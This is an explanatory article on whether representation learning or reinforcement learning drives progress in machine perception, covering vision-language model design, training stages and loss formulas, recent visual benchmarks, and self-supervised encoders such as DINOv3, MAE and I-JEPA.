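# Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning as Sources of Progress in Machine Perception

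## The two kinds of training and what counts as a source of progress

Machine perception is the part of artificial intelligence that extracts information from sensor data, through tasks such as naming the objects in a photograph, transcribing a scanned page, or following one person through a crowded video. The main tool for images and video is the neural network, a function with millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers that training sets from data. These networks have improved greatly since the early 2010s, and researchers disagree about which kind of training is responsible.

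Representation learning trains a network to produce a good description of its input. The network turns an image into lists of numbers (its features, or representation), which later stages use in place of the raw pixels. Most of the training images have no human label, or have only the caption that accompanied them on the web. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces an answer or an action, a scoring rule assigns it a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Both are candidate sources of progress in machine perception, but some people give more credit to better captions, hand-made labels and outside tools. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but it also arises because current systems combine both kinds of training in one pipeline and because "source of progress" can mean several things.

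### From pixels to an answer

The standard design is now the vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a question and writes an answer. ZAYA1-VL-8B, a small model from the company Zyphra, has the usual layout, which *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step.

The system first resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. The vision encoder, a network called a vision transformer, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). In each layer, it then updates every vector with information from the others, an operation called attention. The vectors from the last layer are the features, and the one for a patch of tyre can carry information about the car around it.

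A much smaller network, the projector (also called a "connector", "adapter" or "merger"), passes them to the language model. In ZAYA1-VL-8B it pools each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one and converts the result to the vector size the language model uses for words, so 1,024 vectors become 256. The language model receives these 256 vectors, called visual tokens, followed by the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words. It writes its answer one token at a time, computing at each step a probability for every possible next token given the image, the question and the answer so far. It is trained to predict only text tokens, not visual ones.

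The language model is usually much larger than the encoder. The largest model in Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active for any one token, while its encoder has about 400 million. Yet all the information the language model gets about a particular image has to pass through the encoder. If the encoder's features lack a detail, further training of the language model can't recover it, though the model may still guess it from context. Qwen3-VL reduces this loss by also taking features from three levels of the encoder and adding them to the first three layers of the language model.

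Some developers have dropped the encoder and feed image patches almost directly to the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs by training every part from scratch on the same data, with language backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. The encoder-free models did clearly worse on questions about images, and they still did worse when the researchers enlarged the backbone by as many parameters as the encoder would have had. Models with vision-only modules in the backbone's early layers did about as well as models with a separate encoder. The important factor seems to be having parameters reserved for vision, whether in a separate encoder or in the backbone.

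### Which stage changes which part

Developers train these parts in stages, and most stages change only some of them. During pretraining, the encoder learns either from images alone, for example by predicting hidden patches from visible ones (self-supervised learning), or by matching images with their captions, as CLIP and SigLIP do (language-supervised pretraining). The language model is pretrained separately on text. Joint training then connects the two, usually after a short alignment stage that adjusts only the projector. Next is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to reproduce example answers, and RL comes last. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

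The sizes in the table come from Brown and colleagues for the SigLIP 2 encoder, from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, and from the Chinese company StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026).

| Stage | What the model learns from | Parts it usually updates | Size in a published recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretraining | Hidden patches, or image–caption pairs | Vision encoder | 40 billion image–text samples (SigLIP 2) |
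| Alignment | Captions and transcribed text | Projector | 67 billion tokens (Qwen3-VL) |
| Joint training | Mixed images and text | All three parts | About 2.1 trillion tokens (Qwen3-VL) |
| SFT | Example answers | All three parts | About 226 billion tokens (STEP3-VL-10B) |
| RL | Rewards for the model's own answers | Language model | 1,400 iterations (STEP3-VL-10B) |

Training recipes vary in whether and when they update the vision encoder. StepFun skipped the alignment stage and updated the whole model from the start. The older LLaVA recipe, which the vision experiments in *Byte Language Models* (2026) still follow, keeps the encoder frozen (its parameters fixed) throughout training. Experiments on whether to freeze the encoder have given mixed results, according to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), whose own test favoured updating it by a wide margin. However, that model produces vectors for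 search and comparison and does not answer questions.

The RL row matters most for the dispute. StepFun updated only the language model during RL. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) did the same for its 593 RL steps, which followed some 31,000 steps of SFT. *ASTERISM* (2026) experiments on three models with different language models and encoders, and keeps the encoder and projector frozen in all of them. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) gives one reason for this. Freezing the encoder raised average scores on two InternVL models, and the researchers suspect that long chains of reasoning disturb the link between vision and language. When RL updates only the language model, it cannot improve the visual features, so any gain has to come from how the language model uses them.

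There are exceptions in both directions. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) updated every parameter during post-training, including the encoder's. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) froze the encoder and the language model and trained only a projector of about 50 million parameters, with RL as one of the stages.

### The three formulas

Post-training comes down to a formula that the training procedure pushes down (a loss) or up (an objective). Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, write the SFT loss as

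$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the input (image and question), $y$ is the example answer, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before that one. The model with parameters $\theta$ is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the example's next token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The logarithm of a probability near 1 is near 0, so the loss shrinks as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability. Every token within an answer has equal weight, whether it is a number taken from a chart or the word "therefore".

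RL needs no example answer. The method most common in recent work on open models, GRPO, has the model write a group of $G$ answers $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(G)}$ to the same question. A scoring rule gives each a reward $r_i$, often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the procedure compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. The result, $\hat{A}_i$, is the advantage of answer $i$. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The objective, to be maximised, is

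$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat{A}_1\,\bar\rho_1 + \dots + \hat{A}_G\,\bar\rho_G}{G}\right]$$

where $\bar\rho_i$ is the average, over all the tokens of answer $i$, of the ratio

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{(i)}_t \mid x, y^{(i)}_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y^{(i)}_t \mid x, y^{(i)}_{<t})}$$

and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the parameters with which the model wrote the answers. The ratio $\rho$ measures how much more likely the updated model is to write a given token. Raising $\rho$ on answers with positive advantage raises the objective, and so does lowering it on the others. Full implementations add two brakes. One is clipping, which removes the incentive to move $\rho$ beyond a band around 1. The other is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model. *What to Edit Next*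 (2026), a study of image-editing suggestions, gives ordinary settings: groups of eight and a band from 0.8 to 1.2.

GRPO is more similar to SFT than it looks from the notation. At the start of an update, when $\rho$ equals 1, GRPO moves the parameters in the direction SFT would if it trained on the model's own answers and gave each answer a weight, which can be negative. The weight applies to the whole answer, so if the model misreads the image but reaches the right result by luck, GRPO reinforces the misreading too.

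The subtraction in $\hat{A}_i$ has a second consequence. When all eight answers are wrong, or all eight right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (Implementations keep the standard deviation slightly above zero to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Developers who use other RL algorithms filter their questions for similar reasons. Alibaba's team discarded any image question that an early version of their largest model got wrong in all 16 attempts, and also dropped questions with a pass rate above 90%. StepFun kept only questions that the model answered correctly in some of 24 attempts. RL that rewards only the final answer needs successes to reinforce, so it works on things the model can already do some of the time, and not on, for example, small print that the model never makes out.

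The third formula belongs to DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of answers. Song and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^c \mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c \mid I,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^r \mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r \mid I,q)}\right)\right)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $q$ the question, $y^c$ the chosen answer and $y^r$ the rejected one. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, typically the model before DPO began. $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference signal, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If training starts at the reference model, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

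Whether DPO is RL depends on how RL is defined. Song and colleagues count it as RL and use it as their main example, and there is an algebraic argument for doing so. An ordinary RL problem is to maximise the average reward $r(y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant, which cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The expression inside $\sigma$ is therefore a difference between two implied rewards, and minimising the DPO loss amounts to solving the RL problem for rewards that would explain the recorded preferences.

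The objection to calling DPO reinforcement learning is that its training procedure lacks the trial and error many people mean by RL. During DPO the model writes no answers and nothing scores any. It trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, much as a classifier trains on labelled pairs. Whether DPO counts as RL affects how to interpret the evidence. Song and colleagues gave DPO and SFT the same number of training items, but SFT uses only the chosen answers, while DPO also uses the rejected ones. An advantage for DPO might therefore come entirely from the contrast between good and bad answers, not from reward or exploration. Their results are good evidence about DPO, but whether they carry over to GRPO has to be shown separately.

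### Seeing and concluding

A model can answer a question about an image incorrectly because of an error in perception, which is extracting what is in the image, or in reasoning, which is drawing conclusions from what was extracted. Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in 2021 and 65 in 2023, and the question is how much sales rose. A model that reads the taller bar as 55 and answers 15 has made a perception error, though its subtraction is correct. A model that reads both bars correctly but answers 35 has made a reasoning error. Both answers score zero on a benchmark that marks only the final answer.

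Wu and colleagues measured perception and reasoning separately. They rendered text versions of Sudoku and graph-colouring puzzles as images, so each image had an exact correct transcription. The model had to transcribe the puzzle before reasoning about it. Perception accuracy was the share of transcriptions that matched exactly, so one wrong digit in a Sudoku grid counted as a failure. To measure reasoning, they gave the model the correct transcription and checked whether it solved the puzzle. Scoring reasoning on the model's own transcription would have been simpler but misleading, because a misread puzzle may be easier than the real one, for example if a graph is missing a few edges. They found that SFT and RL both improved reasoning more than perception.

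The method does not extend easily to ordinary photographs, which have no single correct transcription. The border between perception and reasoning is also partly a matter of convention, since noticing that a glass is about to fall off a table could be called either. Even a clear perception failure does not show which part of the model caused it. The features may lack the detail, or they may contain it and the language model may fail to use it.

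Most visual questions require both reading the image and reasoning about it, so improving one ability helps more when the other is already good. For example, a model that misreads nine out of ten charts won't score much above 10% on chart questions even with perfect arithmetic, unless it guesses well. This also makes it hard to divide credit for progress between the two kinds of training.

### Three meanings of "source"

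An ingredient's total contribution is the difference between the finished system and the same system built without it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun was making a claim about total contribution when he likened learning without labels to a cake and RL to the cherry on top. Pretraining is hard to beat on this measure because RL has nothing to reinforce in a model whose answers are all noise.

An ingredient shared by this year's models and last year's can be indispensable and still explain none of the difference between them. Alibaba's team put additional compute into post-training for Qwen3-VL but started from an existing encoder, SigLIP 2. In a model built this way, post-training may account for much of the improvement over the previous one, no matter how much the whole system depends on its encoder.

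Another measure is gain per unit of compute, which depends heavily on what one counts. *LoopVL* (2026) uses 16.81 billion tokens for SFT and 0.006 billion for RL, a ratio of about 2,800 to 1, so even a small gain from RL would look efficient. StepFun's ratio may be much closer to even. Its RL stages had the model write about 6.7 million answers, which at their maximum lengths would total at most roughly 190 billion tokens, in the same range as its SFT. Song and colleagues report that 18 hours of preference training on eight graphics processors improves an encoder for use in VLMs with less than 1% of the compute of standard encoder pretraining. Their method starts from an encoder that has already had that pretraining, so the figure leaves out most of the compute used to produce the final encoder.

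Brown and colleagues propose comparing training approaches by "lifetime compute", $C_{\text{lifetime}} = \sum_s C_s$, which adds up the computation of all the stages $s$ that produce the final model, except instruction tuning (their SFT stage). With a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model matched separately pretrained encoders when their pretraining took 7.4% or 15% of lifetime compute, and clearly beat them when it took 60%. Even when the compute used for pretraining was ignored, more pretraining improved object recognition but not question answering.

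The result is evidence against a separate representation-learning stage, but little evidence against representation learning itself, because the from-scratch encoder also learned features from a large number of captioned images during joint training. That encoder also benefited from training that the budget doesn't count, since an existing VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, wrote the captions for joint training.

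All three measures run into the same difficulty, which a small example with invented numbers makes plain. Suppose a model's benchmark score depends on two stages as follows:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| **Without pretraining** | 10 | 12 |
| **With pretraining** | 50 | 70 |

The two stages together add 60 points. If pretraining is counted first, it adds 40 and RL adds the remaining 20, a third of the total. If RL is counted first, it adds 2 and pretraining adds 58. The model is the same either way, but 18 of the points appear only when both stages are present (70 − 50 − 12 + 10), and these are credited to whichever stage is counted last.

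The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the two orders. It gives RL 11 points and pretraining 49, splitting the 18 equally between them. The rule is fair in a formal sense, but it gives half the weight to an order that developers of VLMs do not use. The relevant figure for RL is 20 for someone deciding what to do next with a pretrained model and 2 for someone asking whether RL could have produced machine vision by itself.

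Accounting for the resources each stage uses does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pretraining uses 100 units and RL uses 5. RL yields 4 points per unit if it comes after pretraining, which yields 0.4, but RL also yields only 0.4 if it comes first.

In every recipe described above, RL starts from a model whose parts have already had extensive training. Before-and-after scores from such runs correspond to the 20 in the example. Measuring the equivalent of the 12 requires running RL on a network that has had no pretraining.

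## What machine perception can do now and what it still gets wrong

In January 2026 the best VLM solved about half of BabyVision, a set of picture puzzles like those in children's workbooks. Later that year Alibaba reported that a model with 27 billion parameters solved about two thirds, and 86% when it could run code. Over the same months other researchers published a test that adults find easy but on which the best models fail nearly every question. An account of where progress in perception comes from has to explain why the gains are both fast and uneven.

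### BabyVision

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) set out to test visual skills that need little language or knowledge. They chose types of puzzle from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, picked about 100 example images, and searched the web for similar ones. They kept 388 questions from roughly 4,000 candidates, after two independent experts checked that each had one clear answer that could be found mainly by looking.

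The questions fall into 22 types in four groups. Fine-grained discrimination includes finding the one figure that differs from its neighbours, and visual tracking includes finding where a winding line ends. Spatial perception includes counting stacked blocks when some are hidden, and pattern recognition means finding the rule behind a series of shapes. About two thirds of the questions have no answer options, which limits lucky guesses.

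One tracking item shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a line to a coloured bin. The lines cross, and the task is to match each object to its bin. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview described each line's route in words, but it switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest model score, 49.7%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus with 14.2%. The best model score on counting stacked blocks was 20.5%, while the adults got every one right. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from a single school. Gemini beat the average three-year-old but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points, or about four questions.

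The researchers attribute these mistakes to a "verbalization bottleneck," in which the model turns the image into something like language before it reasons and loses the exact curve of an edge. This explanation fits the mistakes they show, but they did not test it directly. Scores have risen quickly since then, which suggests that the bottleneck, if it exists, is less severe than the January results implied.

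Most of the later figures were reported by the laboratories that built the models. Alibaba Cloud published scores of 52.3% and 43.3% for Qwen3.5, probably with and without code, since Alibaba's later results separate the two. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8 27B*, a copy of the model card by Alibaba's Qwen team, lists 65.7% "without CI" and 85.6% "with CI" for Qwen3.8-27B. CI almost certainly means code interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, for example to enlarge part of the image or measure a shape. LLM Stats' *BabyVision*, a third-party table, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 68.5%, with no note on tool use.

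| Model | BabyVision score (%) | Code allowed? | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 17.4 | None mentioned | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 22.2 | None mentioned | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7 | None mentioned | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.3 and 52.3 | Probably no and yes | Alibaba Cloud |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.5 | Not stated | LLM Stats |
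| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | No | AlphaNeural (copy of Qwen's card) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.6 | Yes | AlphaNeural (copy of Qwen's card) |
| Adults | 94.1 | No | Chen and colleagues |

Using code raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 65.7% to 85.6%, removing more than half of its errors. The adults, who scored 94.1%, only looked at the pictures, so the fairer comparison is with the model's 65.7%, because 85.6% measures the model together with its software.

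There is less evidence for Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's largest model. According to Free Press Journal's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.8-Max, Its Most Capable AI Model Yet*, Alibaba's charts show a strong BabyVision result, though it falls behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when both models can use Python. The downloadable version accepts only text and its model card has no BabyVision score, so outsiders can't check the visual results on the released weights.

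### Tests that models still fail

A person solving a maze looks back at it many times. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark of tasks that need this repeated looking. It has 85 items, five for each of 17 kinds of task. The tasks involve counting many scattered things, tracing a path through a tangle, or comparing fine details in distant parts of the image.

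Each item begins as a computer-drawn diagram, so the researchers know the exact answer. An image generator then redraws the diagram as a realistic scene with the same positions and counts. In one example, ropes lie tangled on the ground, and the task is to follow one rope from a green "S" through every crossing to its far end, listing the labelled points along the way.

Three people averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per item. GPT-5.5 did best among the models, solving 9 of 85 items (10.6%) and none in 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. With so few items, the models' ranking means little, but their gap to the human score is far too large to be noise.

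Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting lifted accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per item rose nearly a hundredfold. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% whether or not it received the image. No model completed any route on the three tasks that required listing the steps of a path in order, and most went wrong within the first one or two steps. On counting tasks, the models undercounted, and by more as the true number rose.

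Code helped much more. Zhang and colleagues also ran three coding agents, which could write and run their own image-processing programs. The agent built on Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the items, compared with 37.6% for the one built on GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for the one built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per item. They did best on comparison tasks, because a program can cut out a template and measure the match. All three scored zero on the tangled loops. In many failures, a program misread the picture (in one maze it took a shadowed hedge for a corridor), and the agent then looked at the wrong result and accepted it.

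The images are synthetic. The scores date from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the best current result may well be higher.

PerceptionBench (Lin et al., 2026) shows a milder version of the problem. It scores ten abilities separately, including counting, judging depth, localization and not reporting objects that aren't there. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reproduces the official leaderboard as of 21 September. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.7% on localization, 62.4% on counting and 55.5% on depth. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it on recognising attributes (61.8% against 62.1%) but trailed by 24 points on localization, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

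### Segmentation, depth and tracking

Computer vision used to rely on a separate network for each task, but general-purpose models have now caught up with those networks on some tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra and five other general models with specialist networks on 55 benchmarks, and with people where human scores existed.

Segmentation marks which pixels belong to an object, and video segmentation also tracks that object from frame to frame. Depth estimation assigns each pixel a distance from the camera, and 3D reconstruction recovers the shape of a scene from several views.

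| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Next-best general model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (overlap with the true mask) | 81.3 | 70.9 (Fable 5) | 77.0 (SAM 3 Agent) |
| Video segmentation (overlap and boundary accuracy) | 84.5 | 57.9 (Fable 5) | 91.0 (BEE) |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.82 (Muse Spark 1.3) | 0.44 (DA3) |
| 3D reconstruction (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.72 (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 0.61 (VGGT-1B) |

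On video segmentation, Astra scores nearly 27 points above the next-best general model and 6.5 points below the specialist model. Its 3D reconstruction error is about 2.3 times the specialist's. The segmentation lead is less certain than it looks, because Rasheed and colleagues write that extra reasoning does not close the gap to the specialist on that task.

Overall, they found that general models interpret images well but are weaker at measuring or reproducing them exactly. When Astra, working with an image generator, brightened a dark photograph of a bowling alley, four pins became five and the text on a banner changed. On microscope images of tissue, Astra scored 23.8, compared with 57.1 for a specialist model and 82.0 for people. Astra read text about as well as people did, scoring 98.1 to their 98.0.

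Even that result depends on the choice of test. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also measures text recognition, where the best model reached only 45.3%, and counting, where the models averaged 16.0%. All six models compared by Rasheed and colleagues scored between 69.6% and 82.7% on their counting benchmarks, so a claim that models can count should name the benchmark.

### Why a rising score does not reveal its cause

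Comparing Qwen models seems like a good way to find out what drives the gains. On BabyVision, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 17.4% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% without code. The newer model is slightly smaller, so greater size can't explain the improvement.

That still leaves too many possible causes of the 48-point gain to tell which ones contributed. Alibaba may have used a better encoder, more and better image data, or higher-resolution images, which give the encoder more patches for a thin line or a small gap. More RL could have taught the language model to check its answer before giving it. The training data may also have included puzzles like BabyVision's, which have been public since January and now appear in Alibaba's own release tables. Also, Chen and colleagues tested the older model, while Alibaba tested the newer one.

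How much progress there seems to be depends on the benchmark. In Alibaba Cloud's table, Qwen3.5 scored either 43.3% or 52.3% on BabyVision, roughly double Qwen3-VL-235B's 22.2%. On RealWorldQA, a more general test of questions about images, the score rose from 81.3% to 83.9%.

Developers rarely publish enough to show what improved a model's vision. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. Alibaba's release notes highlight reinforcement learning (RL) for agentic work, meaning long tasks with many steps, which is weak evidence about what improved its vision. Qwen3.8-Max also has 2.4 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest Qwen3-VL, so its size could explain some of the improvement. The case for RL relies on open technical reports that give scores after each training stage.

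Tool use further complicates the comparison. Claude Fable 5 went from 3 correct items on ActiveVision to 43 when it could write code, with no additional training. In some of the runs in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, a tool produced the segmentation masks or the model wrote code that generated the depth maps. RL may well have made a model better at using such tools, but the score alone isn't enough to distinguish that from better vision.

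Chen and colleagues compared models within the Qwen3-VL family, changing one thing at a time. The versions with 4, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters scored 14.6%, 13.1%, 17.4% and 22.2%, so scores did not rise steadily with size. Letting the largest model reason at length before answering added 2.7 points. Training the 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 1,400 new puzzles of the same kinds raised its score from 13.1% to 17.9%. Pattern recognition and spatial perception improved by about six points each, but visual tracking fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

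These effects are small next to the 48-point gap between the two generations. But they are weak evidence that RL matters little, because 1,400 puzzles is a tiny training set by the standards of a large laboratory. The experiment also has no run that trains the same model on the same puzzles with SFT, so the 4.8-point gain could come from the reward or simply from practice on similar puzzles.

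## The case for representation learning

At the 2016 NIPS machine-learning conference, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and RL was the cherry. In 2019 he replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" and kept the rest, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019).

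People who share this view accept that RL works, but they claim that a network acquires nearly all the abilities it needs to interpret images before it receives its first reward, and that RL then adjusts those abilities.

For some years the evidence was poor. A common test of features is the linear probe, in which researchers freeze a network and train a simple classifier on its features. The classifier can do well only if the features already separate the categories. In 2018 the best self-supervised network reached 38.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, while networks trained on human labels had already passed 80%. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-supervised networks reached 75.3% in 2020 and 86.5% in 2023, and that its own encoder, built at Meta, reached 88.4%. The best encoder trained on captions scores 89.3%, and the best one trained on labels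 scores 89.5%.

### The argument from information

LeCun argued that when a network must predict more information per training example, fewer examples can train a larger network. A supervised network predicts only a label, and an RL system predicts only the expected reward. A self-supervised network predicts parts of the input itself, which LeCun estimated at millions of bits per example.

An uncompressed colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, with eight bits for each of three colour channels, contains about 1.6 million bits. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, and a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one. StepFun's STEP3-VL-10B wrote about 6.7 million answers during the RL stages of its training. If each had received a right-or-wrong reward, the rewards would have totalled at most 6.7 million bits, about as many as four such images contain.

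A group at DeepMind responded by drawing a cake covered in cherries, to make the point that an RL system can receive many reward signals. Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley used the picture in a 2017 talk and gave Hindsight Experience Replay as an example. This method treats whatever an agent happened to achieve as if it had been the goal, so failed attempts also produce reward. That is a fair answer to the complaint that rewards are rare, but even with a thousand rewards per image, pixels would still outnumber rewards by more than 1,000 to 1.

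The weak point is the count of bits in the image. A photograph of a lawn records the angle of every blade of grass, and almost no question about the photograph depends on those angles. The 1.6 million bits also include random noise from the camera sensor, which no network can predict.

In a study of data selection, Siméoni and colleagues trained one model on a raw pool of web images and another on a selected mixture, for 200,000 steps each, so both processed about the same number of pixels. On a linear probe for recognising plant and animal species, the model trained on raw images scored 70.1% and the other 87.0%. On finding photographs of the same Paris landmark, they scored 63.3 and 85.9. Some of that gain comes from choosing images that resemble standard vision datasets, so the comparison favours the selected mixture. Even so, the number of bits did not determine what the network learned.

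The argument from information explains why reward is a bad place to start when a network has hundreds of millions of untrained parameters. It applies much less to a network that already has good features, because a bit of reward concerns the task directly and most bits of an image do not. The comparison should count only the bits relevant to later tasks, but nobody knows how to do that. Many designers of self-supervised methods have in effect accepted this criticism by no longer training networks to predict pixels.

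### Matching two views of one image

The DINO family of encoders, including DINOv3, learns mainly by self-distillation, which uses two networks of the same design, called the student and the teacher.

1. The program cuts several crops from one image. For DINOv3 it cuts two large crops and eight small ones.
2. The teacher processes only the large crops. The student processes all ten.
3. Each network scores every crop against a long list of categories and turns the scores into probabilities. The categories have no names and no fixed meaning at the start. DINOv3 has about 256,000 of them.
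4. The training procedure adjusts the student so that its probabilities for one crop come closer to the teacher's probabilities for a different crop of the same image.
5. The teacher's parameters move a small distance toward the student's.

The loss in step 4 is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_t^{(k)}(u)\,\log p_s^{(k)}(v)$$

Here $u$ is a large crop given to the teacher, $v$ is another crop given to the student, $K$ is the number of categories, and $p_t^{(k)}$ and $p_s^{(k)}$ are the probabilities that teacher and student assign to category $k$. Suppose there are four categories, the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the student's are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The loss is 1.12. If the student matches the teacher exactly, the loss falls to 0.94.

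When $v$ shows a dog's ear and $u$ shows the whole dog, the student can match the teacher only if its features for the ear carry information about the dog. The angle of the grass behind the dog differs between the crops and doesn't help the student match the teacher, so training tends to remove it from the features.

The fifth step makes the teacher's parameters a moving average of the student's past parameters, $\theta_t \leftarrow m\,\theta_t + (1-m)\,\theta_s$, where $\theta_t$ and $\theta_s$ are the parameters of the teacher and student and $m$ is slightly below 1. With $m = 0.999$, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. The teacher receives no other training. Because of the averaging, it changes more slowly than the student and gives the student a steadier target.

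This loss has a trivial solution, which researchers call collapse. If both networks assign probability 1 to the first category for every image, the loss is exactly zero, lower than the 0.94 of the genuine match, but the features carry no information about the images. DINOv3 prevents the networks from putting every image in one category with a balancing procedure called Sinkhorn–Knopp, which rescales the teacher's probabilities across a batch of images so that the categories receive roughly equal shares. The teacher could also fail by spreading its probability evenly over all categories for every image. Dividing its scores by a small number (the temperature) before converting them to probabilities prevents this by exaggerating the differences between them. A further term in the loss pushes the features of different images apart.

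### Predicting what is hidden

The other family of methods hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. In the masked autoencoder (MAE), the encoder processes only a quarter of the patches, and a small second network reconstructs the pixels of the rest. The loss is the mean squared difference between the reconstructed pixels and the true ones. MAE is the method closest to LeCun's count of bits, but critics object that it uses much of the network's capacity on fine texture.

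I-JEPA, a method LeCun has championed, predicts features instead of pixels. The encoder processes a visible region, a predictor network guesses the features of the hidden blocks, and a moving-average teacher like DINO's supplies the correct features. The loss rewards the network for predicting the position of each blade of grass only if the teacher's features record it. DINOv3 combines both ideas by adding a loss term in which the student predicts the teacher's output for hidden patches.

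Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues (2026), in *Pretext Matters*, compared the three methods on medical images, whose noise makes them a good test of the complaint about useless bits. They trained small encoders from scratch on 4.7 million ultrasound frames, then trained simple classifiers on the frozen features. MAE had the lowest AUROC (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) on all eight diagnostic and anatomical tasks. DINOv3's method had the highest on five and I-JEPA on three. On detecting fatty liver, where the shape and brightness of the whole organ matter, I-JEPA scored 98.7, DINOv3's method 86.7 and MAE 65.9.

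The ranking changed on microscope slides of tissue. DINOv3's method won all five tasks, but I-JEPA fell below MAE on four of them and scored close to chance on most. Evidently, predicting features isn't always safer than predicting pixels. The relevant information on those slides is in small local details, which I-JEPA seems to have discarded. The researchers used each method's published settings, so better tuning might narrow some of these gaps.

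### DINOv3

DINOv3 is the strongest published result for learning from images alone. Its largest version has 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as its predecessor, DINOv2. Its training images came from public Instagram posts.

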